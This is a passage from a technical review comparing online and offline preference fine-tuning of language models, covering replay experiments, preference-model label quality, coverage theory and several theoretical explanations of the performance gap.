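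Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, which is a debatable choice of budget. Online policies generally won more often than offline ones at the same KL divergence, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The difference in best win rates was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain why offline training fell short, since the offline runs had more chances to produce a good policy. The online runs used one fixed setting, which earlier work had tuned on summarisation. For the offline runs, the team tried three learning rates, three values of β and training lengths of 4,000 and 20,000 updates, then pooled the results. However, the comparison covers only prompts from the training set, so it does not show how either regime generalises to new ones.

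### The replay test

The responses from an online run are far more varied than those in a fixed dataset, because they come from thousands of successive versions of the policy. If this variety, or coverage, explains the gap, an offline run on the same responses should do as well as the online run. The team tested this prediction.

1. They ran online training as usual and saved every batch, including the labels from the smaller preference model. A default run of 4,000 updates produces 128,000 pairs.
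2. They went back to the SFT model and trained it offline on the saved batches in their original order.
3. They shuffled the saved pairs at random and trained the SFT model offline on those.

The run in step 2 should reproduce the online run exactly, since it starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. Its training statistics matched to within about 0.1% for most of the run, then drifted slightly, and the final policy performed about as well. But one or two missing batches, or identical text split into different tokens, made the learning curves diverge widely.

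The ordered replay is offline, since its dataset is complete before training begins, but its data is still on-policy at every update because the second run retraces the first. The benefit of online training therefore depends on having suitable responses at each point in training, not on generating them during the run.

Shuffling breaks that match without changing any response or label. Early in training, the policy learns from responses generated by much later versions of itself, and near the end it learns from responses generated by much earlier ones. On three of the four datasets, the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training, so coverage alone cannot explain the gap there. On Chatbot Arena, where the gap was smaller, the shuffled run came much closer to online training, and coverage may explain most of the gap.

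The training data does not need to match the current policy perfectly. Performance stayed the same when the team shuffled the data slightly, and fell only when they shuffled it substantially. This fits what Lanchantin and colleagues found in mathematics, where refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it every update. The parallel is loose, because a shuffled dataset includes responses from later versions of the policy, while a semi-online run has only responses from older versions.

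The idea for the test came from 2021 work by Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney on RL agents that learn from another agent's experience. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) distinguishes two versions of such an agent. A "tandem" agent receives the original batches in their original order but starts from different random weights, and a "passive" agent draws at random from everything the first agent collected. DeepMind's shuffled run resembles the passive agent, although the team calls it a tandem experiment. Unlike either agent, the shuffled run starts from the same weights as the run it copies, so a different starting point cannot explain its worse result.

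### Better responses did not make better offline data

Offline training might also fall behind because its dataset contains mediocre responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated both responses to every prompt with policies from the end of online training, which had very high win rates. The golden model labelled the pairs. Even after 20,000 updates, offline training on this dataset improved only slightly on the SFT model and ended far below the policies that generated the data.

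A possible reason is that the IPO and DPO losses depend only on the margin between the two responses, so training on a pair of excellent responses teaches the policy to prefer one to the other but not to make both more probable. If the SFT model would almost never write either response, learning which is better may have little effect on what it writes.

The team then varied who wrote each side of the pair:

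| Writers of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| SFT model on both sides (approximated by the original pairs) | Hard to beat |
| SFT model and the online policy after 800 updates | Similar, with the better of the two depending on the dataset |
| Online policy after 800 and after 4,000 updates | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 updates on both sides | Little better than the SFT model |

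Including at least one response from the SFT model in each pair helped. This keeps the data closer to the policy during the first updates. A large difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself, since the pairs from 800 and 4,000 updates differed this much and training on them still went poorly.

In these experiments, the quality of responses did not make up for their being far from the policy's distribution. This matters for the many offline studies that use responses from much stronger models. The result may not apply to supervised fine-tuning, where the loss directly raises the probability of a good response.

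### Ranking responses and writing them

Any policy trained with DPO or IPO can also serve as a classifier. Given two responses, it ranks higher the one whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model. Offline training directly teaches the policy to rank responses, while online training uses a separate preference model to rank them. If the separate model is more accurate, the online policy may do better simply because it learns from more accurate rankings.

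Tang and colleagues found that the separate model was more accurate. It reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on its training pairs, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. It also ranked responses from an online run more accurately than either the online or the offline policy did, although its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data.

Policies that ranked the original pairs more accurately did not write better responses. Offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy, while online policies stayed just under 50% but had higher win rates. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation. Even the online policies could not rank pairs of their own responses better than chance.

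This is good evidence against trying to close the gap by making the policy a better classifier. It is much weaker evidence about how much online training depends on the labeller's accuracy, because the experiment did not train the same online policy with more and less accurate preference models.

In the same runs, the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the original pairs fell under every kind of training, and most under offline training. Offline policies widened the margin mainly by lowering the log-probability of the rejected responses even further. This made them better at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses, but it did not determine which responses would gain the lost probability.

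### Other losses and larger models

If the contrast between two responses causes the gap, a loss without that contrast should narrow it. The team tested this with best-of-2, which takes two responses to a prompt and fine-tunes the policy only on the better one. The gap remained on two of the three datasets. On the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training did about as well as online training, and slightly better at high KL divergence.

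The replay test gave a different result with the best-of-2 loss. Offline training on the shuffled data roughly matched online training over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached, so the variety of the online responses seems to explain most of the gap, and their order seems to matter little. This makes sense for an imitation loss, which pulls the policy towards a good response however improbable that response is. The cause of the gap can therefore change with the loss, even when the size of the gap looks similar.

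The team also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. For each size, they took the 90th percentile of the win rates from each type of training and divided it by the same percentile for online training. On two of three datasets, shuffled replay came much closer to online training as the policy grew, and ordinary offline training also got closer, but far more slowly. On Chatbot Arena, the pattern was less clear, and online and offline training were already close at 3 billion parameters.

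These comparisons varied more than policy size. The larger models trained for fewer updates and with smaller batches because compute was limited. The preference model stayed at 770 million parameters, which may have held back the larger online policies and made the gap look smaller. The paper predicts that a larger preference model would raise the online peak and widen the gap again.

### The separate preference model

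In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue that explanations based on fresh responses leave out the quality of the labeller. Iterative DPO normally uses a separate, or explicit, preference model, while offline DPO has only the implicit one formed by the policy's own probabilities. Both models learn from the same pairs, but they may not learn equally well.

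The controlled experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. A reward model based on Mistral-7B supplied the true preferences. Iterative DPO ran in three rounds, each on a third of the prompts. In every round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and the separate preference model selected the best and worst to form a pair. With one pass through the prompts in batches of 64, the run made only about 73 updates and refreshed its responses about every 24 updates.

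To bring the separate model's knowledge into offline training, the researchers devised a method called DP3O. It fits a preference model to the stored pairs, then has that model estimate the probability p that the preferred response in each pair really is better. The policy trains towards

q = α + (1 − α) · p

instead of towards certainty. With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With α = 0 and p = 0.7, the policy learns to favour the preferred response with a probability of 70%, and the loss pushes back if it becomes more confident than that. Researchers call such a target a soft label, and a plain choice of winner a hard label.

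The policies' win rates, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model's responses and with the preferred responses in the dataset, were as follows:

| Source of the preference signal | Offline | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels offline; the policy's implicit preferences when iterating | 63.26% (DPO) | 66.76% |
| Separate model, hard labels | not reported | 72.69% |
| Separate model, soft labels | 67.95% (DP3O) | 74.25% |

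The usual comparison, between offline DPO and iterative DPO with a separate model, shows a gap of 9.43 points. Using the policy's implicit preferences as labels instead of the separate model's reduces the gap by 63%, to 3.50 points. DP3O closes about half of the original gap without new responses, so the paper somewhat overstates its performance in describing it as comparable to iterative DPO.

The table also suggests that fresh responses help more with a good labeller. Iterating adds 3.50 points when the policy labels its own responses and 6.30 when a separate model provides soft labels. With 2,500 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of up to about one point, and variation between training runs adds to that. The larger gaps in the table are probably real, but the difference between 3.50 and 6.30 could be noise.

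Zhang, Zhou and Cai attribute the separate model's ability to learn more from the same pairs to its smaller output layer. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the separate version uses about 2,000 parameters to turn the network's final state into one score, while the implicit version relies on the probabilities of every token, which it computes with an output layer of about 103 million parameters. The implicit version's greater flexibility makes it easier for it to memorise noise. When the researchers assigned the training labels at random, the implicit model learned them almost perfectly over three passes, while the separate model stayed at chance.

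A simpler explanation for part of the separate model's advantage may be a higher learning rate. The paper's main text describes the same learning rate and batch size for all the controlled experiments, but its appendix lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for the separate model and 10⁻⁶ for the policies. With so few updates, the lower rate could have left the implicit model undertrained.

The benefit also depends on reasonably good labels. When the researchers reversed each label with a probability of 30%, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.40% to 49.13%, and DP3O did better than both at 59.60%. When they raised the probability to 45%, iterative DPO fell to 11.33%, compared with 37.62% for offline DPO. Using an unreliable model to choose the best and worst of eight responses probably made things worse, since its errors are likely to be largest at the extremes.

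DP3O improved on DPO by less in tests with larger models. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2%. The DPO scores came from an earlier publication, so small differences in training or evaluation could account for some of the improvement.

### When fresh responses help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the benefit of fresh responses depends on how far the task requires the policy to move. If the reference model already writes high-reward responses fairly often, stored data will contain many of them. If such responses are rare, the policy has to reach them in stages, and each stage needs new samples.

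The test used rewards based on response length, where the right answer is known. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the best ones were very unlike the reference model's. In another, the best length was the dataset average, about 203, which the reference model already produced often. The policy learned from a reward model fitted to preference pairs, as in ordinary preference training.

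The team varied how many responses the policy wrote between rounds of updates, from 64 to 256, and used 64 responses for each update. In this report's terms, s ranged from 1 to 4. Fresher data gave faster progress and better results when the policy had to learn to write very short responses, but it made almost no difference when the target was the average length. The advantage of fresh data grew when the team also skewed the preference data away from what the reference model wrote.

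Tajwar and colleagues saw harm at an interval of 3 or 4, while Lanchantin and colleagues saw none at 100. This may be partly because Tajwar and colleagues mostly compared policies after equal numbers of updates, which makes a slower run look worse even if it would catch up later. The policy probably also changed by a different amount per update in the two studies. The length tasks are therefore better evidence of when staleness matters than of how much staleness a real training run can tolerate.

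Training on old responses and training on the same response repeatedly also had different effects. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, probably because it limits the influence of responses that the current policy has moved away from. An imitation method without that limit did better with two updates than with one, but many more hurt its performance.

The loss also mattered. Unlike fine-tuning on preferred responses alone, DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses. In the two length tasks with a target far from the average length, offline DPO did much better than this fine-tuning, and DPO on fresh responses did better still. When the target was the average length, all the methods performed similarly. A strong offline loss can therefore close part of the gap, but in these tests it did not match training on fresh responses.

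In these experiments, DPO made both responses in a pair less probable with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the lost probability went to responses outside the dataset, which could be good or bad. With Mistral-7B and pairs from models of different strength, the preferred responses became more probable instead. The loss of probability that Tang and colleagues saw is therefore common but does not always happen.

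When probability moves to responses outside the dataset, the policy in online training soon generates some of them, and the labeller can mark down the bad ones. Extra offline passes cannot provide this correction. Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that responses from the current policy reveal ranking failures that fixed pairs can miss, though they add that the policy can learn only from what it produces.

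### Do the explanations compete?

The DeepMind experiments seem to conflict with the 2026 experiments of Zhang, Zhou and Cai. In DeepMind's replay test, most of the online advantage disappeared on three datasets when the data was shuffled, even though its labels still came from a separate preference model. In the 2026 experiments, removing the separate model eliminated more than half of the advantage, although the policy continued to write new responses.

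A difference in labelling could explain this. At DeepMind, the golden model always chose the response it considered better, so the offline pairs had no labelling errors by the standard of the final test, and a separate model fitted to them could only add errors. Zhang, Zhou and Cai instead sampled labels from the golden model's probabilities, and they estimate that about 30% went against the better response. A separate model can average out some of that noise, while the implicit model tends to memorise it. Human labels are also noisy, so in this respect their newer set-up is closer to ordinary practice.

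DeepMind also trained for longer, with 4,000 updates rather than 73, and used a learning rate ten times higher. Its policy would have changed much more, so stale responses had more time to become a problem. Each experiment may therefore have made one cause look larger than it would in a typical training run.

Results from other groups support the view that the causes combine, since fresh responses and good labels both seem to matter. Lanchantin and colleagues found a clear gap with the same labeller in both regimes, while Guo and colleagues reversed the online advantage in summarisation by switching to a weaker annotator. Tajwar and colleagues offer a reason why fresh responses help more on some tasks than on others. Formal work on coverage, including *The Importance of Online Data*, describes the role of the stored responses more precisely.

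Researchers who experiment offline can remove the difference in labeller by scoring stored pairs with the preference model that the online run will use. Reproducing the effect of fresh responses is harder. Saved data from an earlier online run might help, but training on such data came close to online training in only some of the DeepMind tests, and it requires paying for the earlier run.

It is also uncertain how well these explanations apply to current models. The DeepMind policies belong to the T5 family, published in 2020, and most of the other controlled tests used Pythia models from 2023 with fewer than 3 billion parameters. No policy in the three studies had more than 11 billion parameters. In the DeepMind results, the order of the responses seemed to matter less as models grew. If that holds, saved online data would be more useful for large models than one would expect from the smallest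 policies. But the comparison covered only three model sizes, trained with different batch sizes and numbers of updates, and the trend was not clear on every dataset.

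## What does theory predict about when the gap appears?

Online preference training usually adds no new human judgement, because its reward model is trained on the same pairs that an offline method would use. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no computation on a dataset can add information about where the data came from. Fitting a reward model can therefore lose information about human preferences but not add any, and sampling from the policy cannot restore what is lost. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) add in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that an ideal algorithm could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy.

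Online training tends to outperform offline training, even though scoring new responses with a learned reward model adds no information beyond the preference pairs that model was trained on. The advantage must therefore come from how online training uses those pairs. This reasoning doesn't apply when a checker compares a mathematical answer with the known one, because each new response then brings new information.

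### Coverage

Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the responses that a policy might write. Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the source of the data produces response y to prompt x. The data covers a policy π with constant C if

π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ≤ C

for every prompt and response. With C = 10, the policy writes no response more than ten times as often as the data source does. This limits how much an error that is small on the data can grow on the policy's own responses.

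*The Importance of Online Data* takes the reference model as the data source and distinguishes two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires a single constant, C_glo, to hold for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a constant, C_loc, to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Global coverage is demanding because "every possible policy" includes one that always gives the same response. C_glo must therefore be at least 1 divided by the reference model's probability for that response. If a response has 50 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/10, C_glo is at least 10⁵⁰. Language models give every response some probability, so C_glo is finite, but it can be far too large for a useful guarantee.

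The paper proves an upper bound on how far each type of training falls short of the best policy. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned rewards on responses from the reference model. The shortfall is at most on the order of C_glo·√ε for DPO and C_loc·√ε for online reward maximisation, and C_loc is never larger than C_glo.

Online training needs only local coverage because it estimates the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, so it penalises any move away from the reference model. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the best policy for that reward model has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most 2R/β. The DPO loss also contains the reference model, but it compares the policy with it only on the stored pairs, so the policy is free to change on other responses.

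### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, a, b and c, and that the stored data compares only a with b. Here are the reference model and two policies that training might produce:

| | a | b | c | KL divergence from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Policy 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 1.81 |

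The DPO loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of a relative to b. For policy 1, this margin is log(0.60/0.45) − log(0.30/0.45) = log 2. For policy 2, it is log(0.06/0.45) − log(0.03/0.45), which is also log 2. If labellers prefer a and β is 0.1, both policies have a loss of about 0.659. Their losses would remain equal however many more comparisons of a with b were added, even though policy 2 produces c 91% of the time and no labeller has judged c.

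The KL divergence does tell them apart. For policy 2 it is

0.06·ln(0.06/0.45) + 0.03·ln(0.03/0.45) + 0.91·ln(0.91/0.10) ≈ −0.12 − 0.08 + 2.01 = 1.81

Sampling from policy 2 would reveal the problem immediately, because about 91 of every 100 responses would be c. Each c adds ln 9.1, or about 2.21, to the sum used to estimate the average, so the penalty rises sharply. The reward model also scores these responses, and if c scores below a, the next update makes c less probable. Online DPO has no separate KL penalty, but it can form pairs that include c, while the stored data has no such pairs.

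This protection depends on the accuracy of the reward model, which also has no judgements of c to learn from. Policy 2 is the best policy for a reward model that scores c about 4.2β above a. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.42, which predicts that labellers would choose c over a in 60% of comparisons. A modest error in the reward model could therefore lead online training to policy 2 as well. The general bound on the KL divergence is also loose here. With scores between −1 and 1, it allows 20 nats, but no policy in this example can exceed ln 10, or about 2.3.

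The formal proof in *The Importance of Online Data* uses a more extreme case, where the reference model never generates the third response. Any policy that does generate it has infinite KL divergence from the reference model, however accurate its implied rewards are on the other two. With β = 0.1, underestimating those two rewards by 0.01 each moves about 9.5% of the probability to the third response.

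Unlike the model in this example, a neural network does not learn about each response separately. The paper also analyses a linear model in which responses share features. In that model, DPO can correctly raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data while lowering the probabilities of both responses in a stored pair. Data can therefore be adequate without containing the best responses, as long as it covers the features that make them good.

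To test the role of the KL penalty, the paper introduces Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). HyPO trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's responses. It doesn't label these responses, so better labels cannot explain any improvement. On summarisation, the results over three runs were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Policy size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
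|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The KL divergence fell clearly at both policy sizes. The improvement in win rate is less certain for the smaller policy, where it is small compared with the spread between runs. HyPO still scored below published results for PPO, so controlling the KL divergence seems to recover only part of the online advantage. DeepMind's replay test also suggests that coverage isn't the whole explanation, since varied data alone usually closed little of the gap.

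### When judging is easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues first prove that offline and online training produce the same policy under ideal conditions. Every policy implies a reward function, as the derivation of DPO shows. Offline training searches for the policy whose implied rewards best explain the labels. Online training searches for the reward model that best explains the labels, then finds the best policy for it. The two methods produce the same policy if both searches cover the same set of reward functions and both find the exact optimum. When training includes a reference model, the proof also assumes that the policy network can represent the best of all possible policies.

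This equivalence holds no matter how few pairs there are or how poorly they cover the possible responses. In the three-response example, the pairs leave the reward of c as undetermined as its probability, so both searches have many equally good solutions. The equivalence applies to the complete sets of these solutions. It is compatible with the coverage results because the coverage theorem limits the reward model's scores but not the rewards that a DPO policy implies, so the two searches no longer cover the same set.

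Swamy and colleagues next looked for a gap under conditions close to those of the proof. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the DPO loss and the same hyper-parameters throughout. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, learned from the same pairs and had only one extra linear layer. In the runs that they call online, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the following win rates against human-written summaries, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4o as the judge:

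| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With equal numbers of updates, online DPO from the SFT model beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes. But as described, each run uses summaries sampled from the policy it starts from, so the run from the SFT model is closer to offline training on the model's own summaries, with labels from a separate model. Its advantage may come from the source of the summaries, the labels, or the choice of the best and worst of 25, but not from refreshing the summaries during training.

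The researchers then tested other explanations. If extra samples made a good policy easier to find, adding prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the training set barely changed the win rate. Better control of the KL divergence could not explain the whole gap either, because all the runs used the same form of regularisation.

They propose instead that online training has an advantage when judging a response is simpler than producing one. To judge a route through a maze, a model only has to check that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To produce a route, it needs to know the right direction at every junction. A similar difference exists in text, because a reward model gives one score to a finished response, while a policy must choose each token in light of everything that could follow it. If r is the reward and there is no reference model, the score behind each next-token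 choice in the best policy (with β = 1) is

Q(text so far, next token) = log Σ exp( r(completed response) )

where the sum covers every response that begins with that text and token. Even a simple r can produce a complicated Q.

Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. If human preferences follow a fairly simple rule, the reward model can learn it from limited data. Optimising a policy against that model then leads only to policies that are best for some simple reward. Offline training searches a larger set, including policies that fit the stored labels but correspond to no simple rule. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the optimisation is exact, online training gives the same result as offline training restricted to the smaller set. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction without first fitting a reward model.

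Two findings suggest that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the policies' implied rewards did.

According to this explanation, online training should lose its advantage when judging an output is no simpler than producing it. The researchers created two such tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan. Online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with 49.7% to 59.3% for ordinary summaries. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Predicting this score requires something close to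 knowing the human summary, which would also make it easy to write a good summary. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO scored 0.354.

Both results fit the prediction and support the explanation behind it, but they don't rule out coverage or label quality as the cause. The stored pairs cover two-word summaries better than ordinary ones because there are far fewer plausible two-word summaries. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model isn't given the human summary for a new post, so its labels are probably poor.

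The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited preference data, because the stored pairs would then fully determine the best policy. Swamy and colleagues compared the two types of training on smaller and smaller subsets of their dataset and found a roughly constant gap. They suggest that even the full dataset is much too small for the gap to close. If so, the prediction is still untested.

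### When the networks are too limited

With unlimited data, the result can still depend on what each network is able to represent. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimises the policy against it online. They assume exact optimisation and obtain four cases:

| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model cannot |
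|---|---|---|
| **The policy network can represent the best policy** | Both methods find the best policy | DPO does at least as well |
| **The policy network cannot** | Two-stage training does at least as well | Either can win, but they tie if both networks represent the same rewards |

Either method can therefore have the advantage. DPO does not use a separate reward model, so it avoids the errors that a weak one would pass on to the policy. But when the policy network is weak and the reward model is good, training against the reward model can find the best policy that the network can represent. DPO may settle on a worse one, because the policy that best fits the preference labels does not always have the highest reward.

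Shi and colleagues also analyse online DPO, but their version labels fresh responses according to people's true preferences, so it receives new human judgement, unlike the set-up in the puzzle. Even so, they construct a case with a limited policy network where online DPO does no better than offline DPO, and both do worse than two-stage training. But when the policy and reward networks are limited in equivalent ways, online DPO can beat the other two methods. A limited model must make errors somewhere, and training on current responses can move those errors to responses the policy rarely writes.

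A separate reward model can also be more accurate than DPO when data is limited. Suppose a response has d measurable features but only k of them affect its reward. In a simplified task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model can have a squared error of about k·log(d)/n after n comparisons, while DPO's is about d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO's error would be about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't benefit from the simple reward because the policy also has to learn the value of possible continuations, which can depend on all d features.

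The reward model achieves the faster rate only with an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical when d is large. The proof for a more practical estimator gives an error of about √(k·log(d)/n). This error falls more slowly as n grows, and by the time n reaches d², it is no better than DPO's rate. The result therefore shows how a simple reward could favour a separate reward model, but not how large the benefit is in practice.

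Shi and colleagues tested these ideas with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, and lost to it when only the reward model was limited. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, reward models learned the preferences better than DPO did as the data became scarcer. The first test compares two online methods, so it supports the theory about limited networks but does not measure the gap between offline and online training.

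### Picking the best response and matching the whole policy

A policy can give the best response the highest probability and still have the wrong probabilities for the others. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyses how quickly training makes the best response the most probable and how quickly it gets all the probabilities right. Greedy methods optimise their current reward estimate, with a KL penalty, and don't deliberately explore responses whose quality is uncertain.

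In offline training, the expected loss from choosing the response that the learned reward ranks highest falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, n. The loss from errors across the whole policy falls only in proportion to 1/n. Reducing the loss from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons for the whole policy, but only about 3 times as many for the highest-ranked response. In online training, the total loss from choosing a response that isn't the best stays below a fixed limit however long the run continues.

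These results suggest that online training adds little when the goal is to pick the best response and offline data is plentiful. But they rest on strong assumptions. The true reward must be among those the model can learn, the offline responses must come from the reference model, and each prompt must have one best response that leads the others by a fixed margin. The margin is hard to justify in open-ended chat, where a small change in wording often makes no difference to quality. Kang tests the theory only in a simulation. Chatbots also usually sample from their policy, so users see responses other than the top-ranked one.

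### When preferences do not fit one scale

The results above mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a score on one scale. If real preferences fit that model, unlimited data can lead DPO to the same best policy whichever responses the sampler produces. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens to IPO when preferences do not have to fit it. The best IPO policy is then

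π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( w(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response from the sampler. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) Changing the sampler changes the opponents, and therefore the score.

Suppose response a beats b and c 60% of the time each, while b beats c 95% of the time. If the sampler generates all three equally often, w is 0.57 for a and 0.62 for b. IPO with a uniform reference model then ranks b first because b beats c so often, even though a beats both alternatives. If the sampler instead generates a and b 45% of the time each and c only 10%, w is 0.56 for a and 0.50 for b, so a ranks first. Online training could therefore correct the offline ranking as weak responses become rarer.

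On-policy sampling can also make training unstable. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 80% of the time, there is no best response. Chen and colleagues give a condition under which a policy that repeatedly trains on its own responses never converges. With a fixed reference model, the policy in this example fails to converge when β is below about 0.17, so it cycles at β = 0.1 but converges at β = 1. Mixing in responses from a fixed source makes training more stable.

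Even when preferences follow a clear order, refreshing the reference model after every round eventually leads the policy to give only the top-ranked response. A fixed reference model prevents complete collapse, but a low β or more on-policy sampling can still leave very little variety in the policy's responses. In this theory, each round trains the policy to the exact optimum before new sampling begins, so this setup is closer to iterative training with a long interval than to online training with s = 1.

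Chen and colleagues simulated these dynamics with preferences built from human ratings of sets of four responses. Oscillation was common in the 118 sets with cyclic preferences, and collapse was common in the 4,924 sets with a consistent order. But the researchers compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, which may have created some of the cycles. They did not train a language model, so the simulations don't show how often these problems occur in practice.

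### Predictions and tests

The most useful disagreement between the theories is about which extra preference data would help. In the three-response example, more comparisons of a with b would not improve coverage, but they could help a policy learn a complicated function from noisy labels. Comparisons that include c could both improve coverage and help the policy learn the function.

| Theory | What should shrink the gap | Tests so far |
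|---|---|---|
| Coverage, in *The Importance of Online Data* | Pairs that cover more of what the policy might write, or a KL penalty estimated on the policy's own responses | The KL penalty improved offline DPO in summarisation and chat. Wider coverage had mixed results in DeepMind's replay test. |
| Judging is easier than producing, from Swamy and colleagues | Very short responses, rewards as complicated as the policy itself, or unlimited preference data | The gap nearly vanished in one task of each of the first two kinds, both with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The effect of unlimited data is untested. |
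| Limited networks and sparse rewards, from Shi and colleagues | A policy network that can represent the best policy, or more preference pairs; a weak reward model may reverse the gap | Small experiments support the effects of limited networks, but they compare two online methods. Reward models also learned better than DPO from few pairs. |
| Picking the best response, from Kang | A clear best response to each prompt, and an evaluation that counts only the top choice | Simulation only |
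| Dependence on the sampler, from Chen and colleagues | Preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, with unlimited data and a flexible enough policy | Simulations show oscillation and collapse under repeated sampling, but do not measure the gap in a trained language model. |

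## When does offline training match or beat online training?

Offline training has matched or beaten online training in several studies. In most of them, the stored responses already resembled what the model would write, the researchers adapted the loss to old data, or the online run relied on a reward model that may have been unreliable. The evidence is strongest for adapting the loss, because *Humanline* gave offline and online training the same number of examples and labelled them with the same reward model. In other studies where offline training won, the online run had a smaller sampling budget or settings that the researchers describe as unoptimised.

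### A short online warm-up

Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, report a large win for a method that ends in offline DPO. It brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 62.4% on MATH-500, the test called Math500 above, while GRPO reached 51.6% and took several times as much compute. The method, G2D, has three stages:

1. The starting model trains online with GRPO for K updates, using two rollouts per prompt.
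2. The researchers freeze the resulting policy, which writes eight solutions to each of 1,500 problems. A checker marks them. Each problem with both correct and incorrect solutions supplies one random pair.
3. A fresh copy of the starting model trains on those pairs with offline DPO for three passes.

Because the last stage starts again from the original model, the warm-up can affect the final policy only through the data.

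| | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | GPU-hours | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1% | – | 45.8% | – |
| Offline DPO, no warm-up (K = 0) | 56.2% | 2.2 | 47.1% | 2.6 |
| G2D, K = 150 | 62.4% | 3.8 | 46.4% | 4.5 |
| G2D, K = 500 | 58.5% | 10.4 | 49.4% | 11.4 |
| G2D, K = 1,000 | 57.6% | 20.8 | 47.9% | 21.8 |
| GRPO, 2 rollouts per prompt | 51.6% | 26.6 | 46.1% | 27.2 |
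| GRPO, 4 rollouts per prompt | 53.2% | 52.2 | 47.5% | 54.2 |

The GPU-hours for G2D seem to include the warm-up, since they rise with its length, K, but they are hard to reconcile with the hours for GRPO. On Qwen, 1,000 GRPO updates took 26.6 hours, while a warm-up of the same length plus the two later stages took only 20.8. At the GRPO run's speed, a 150-update warm-up alone would take 4.0 hours, more than the 3.8 reported for all three stages. Counting 4.0 hours for the warm-up and 2.2 for the later stages gives 6.2 hours, about a quarter of the GRPO total. The claimed saving therefore holds, although it leaves out the compute needed to find the best K. That value was 150 for one model and 500 for the other, and Verma and Ravindran identified both from scores on MATH-500 itself.

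The GRPO baseline is a bigger problem, as it improved Qwen by only 2.5 points. In *Humanline*, a Qwen2.5 model about a fifth of the size (1.5 billion parameters) reached 59.3% on the same test with online GRPO. The evaluation settings may differ, but one would not expect the larger model to score almost 8 points lower.

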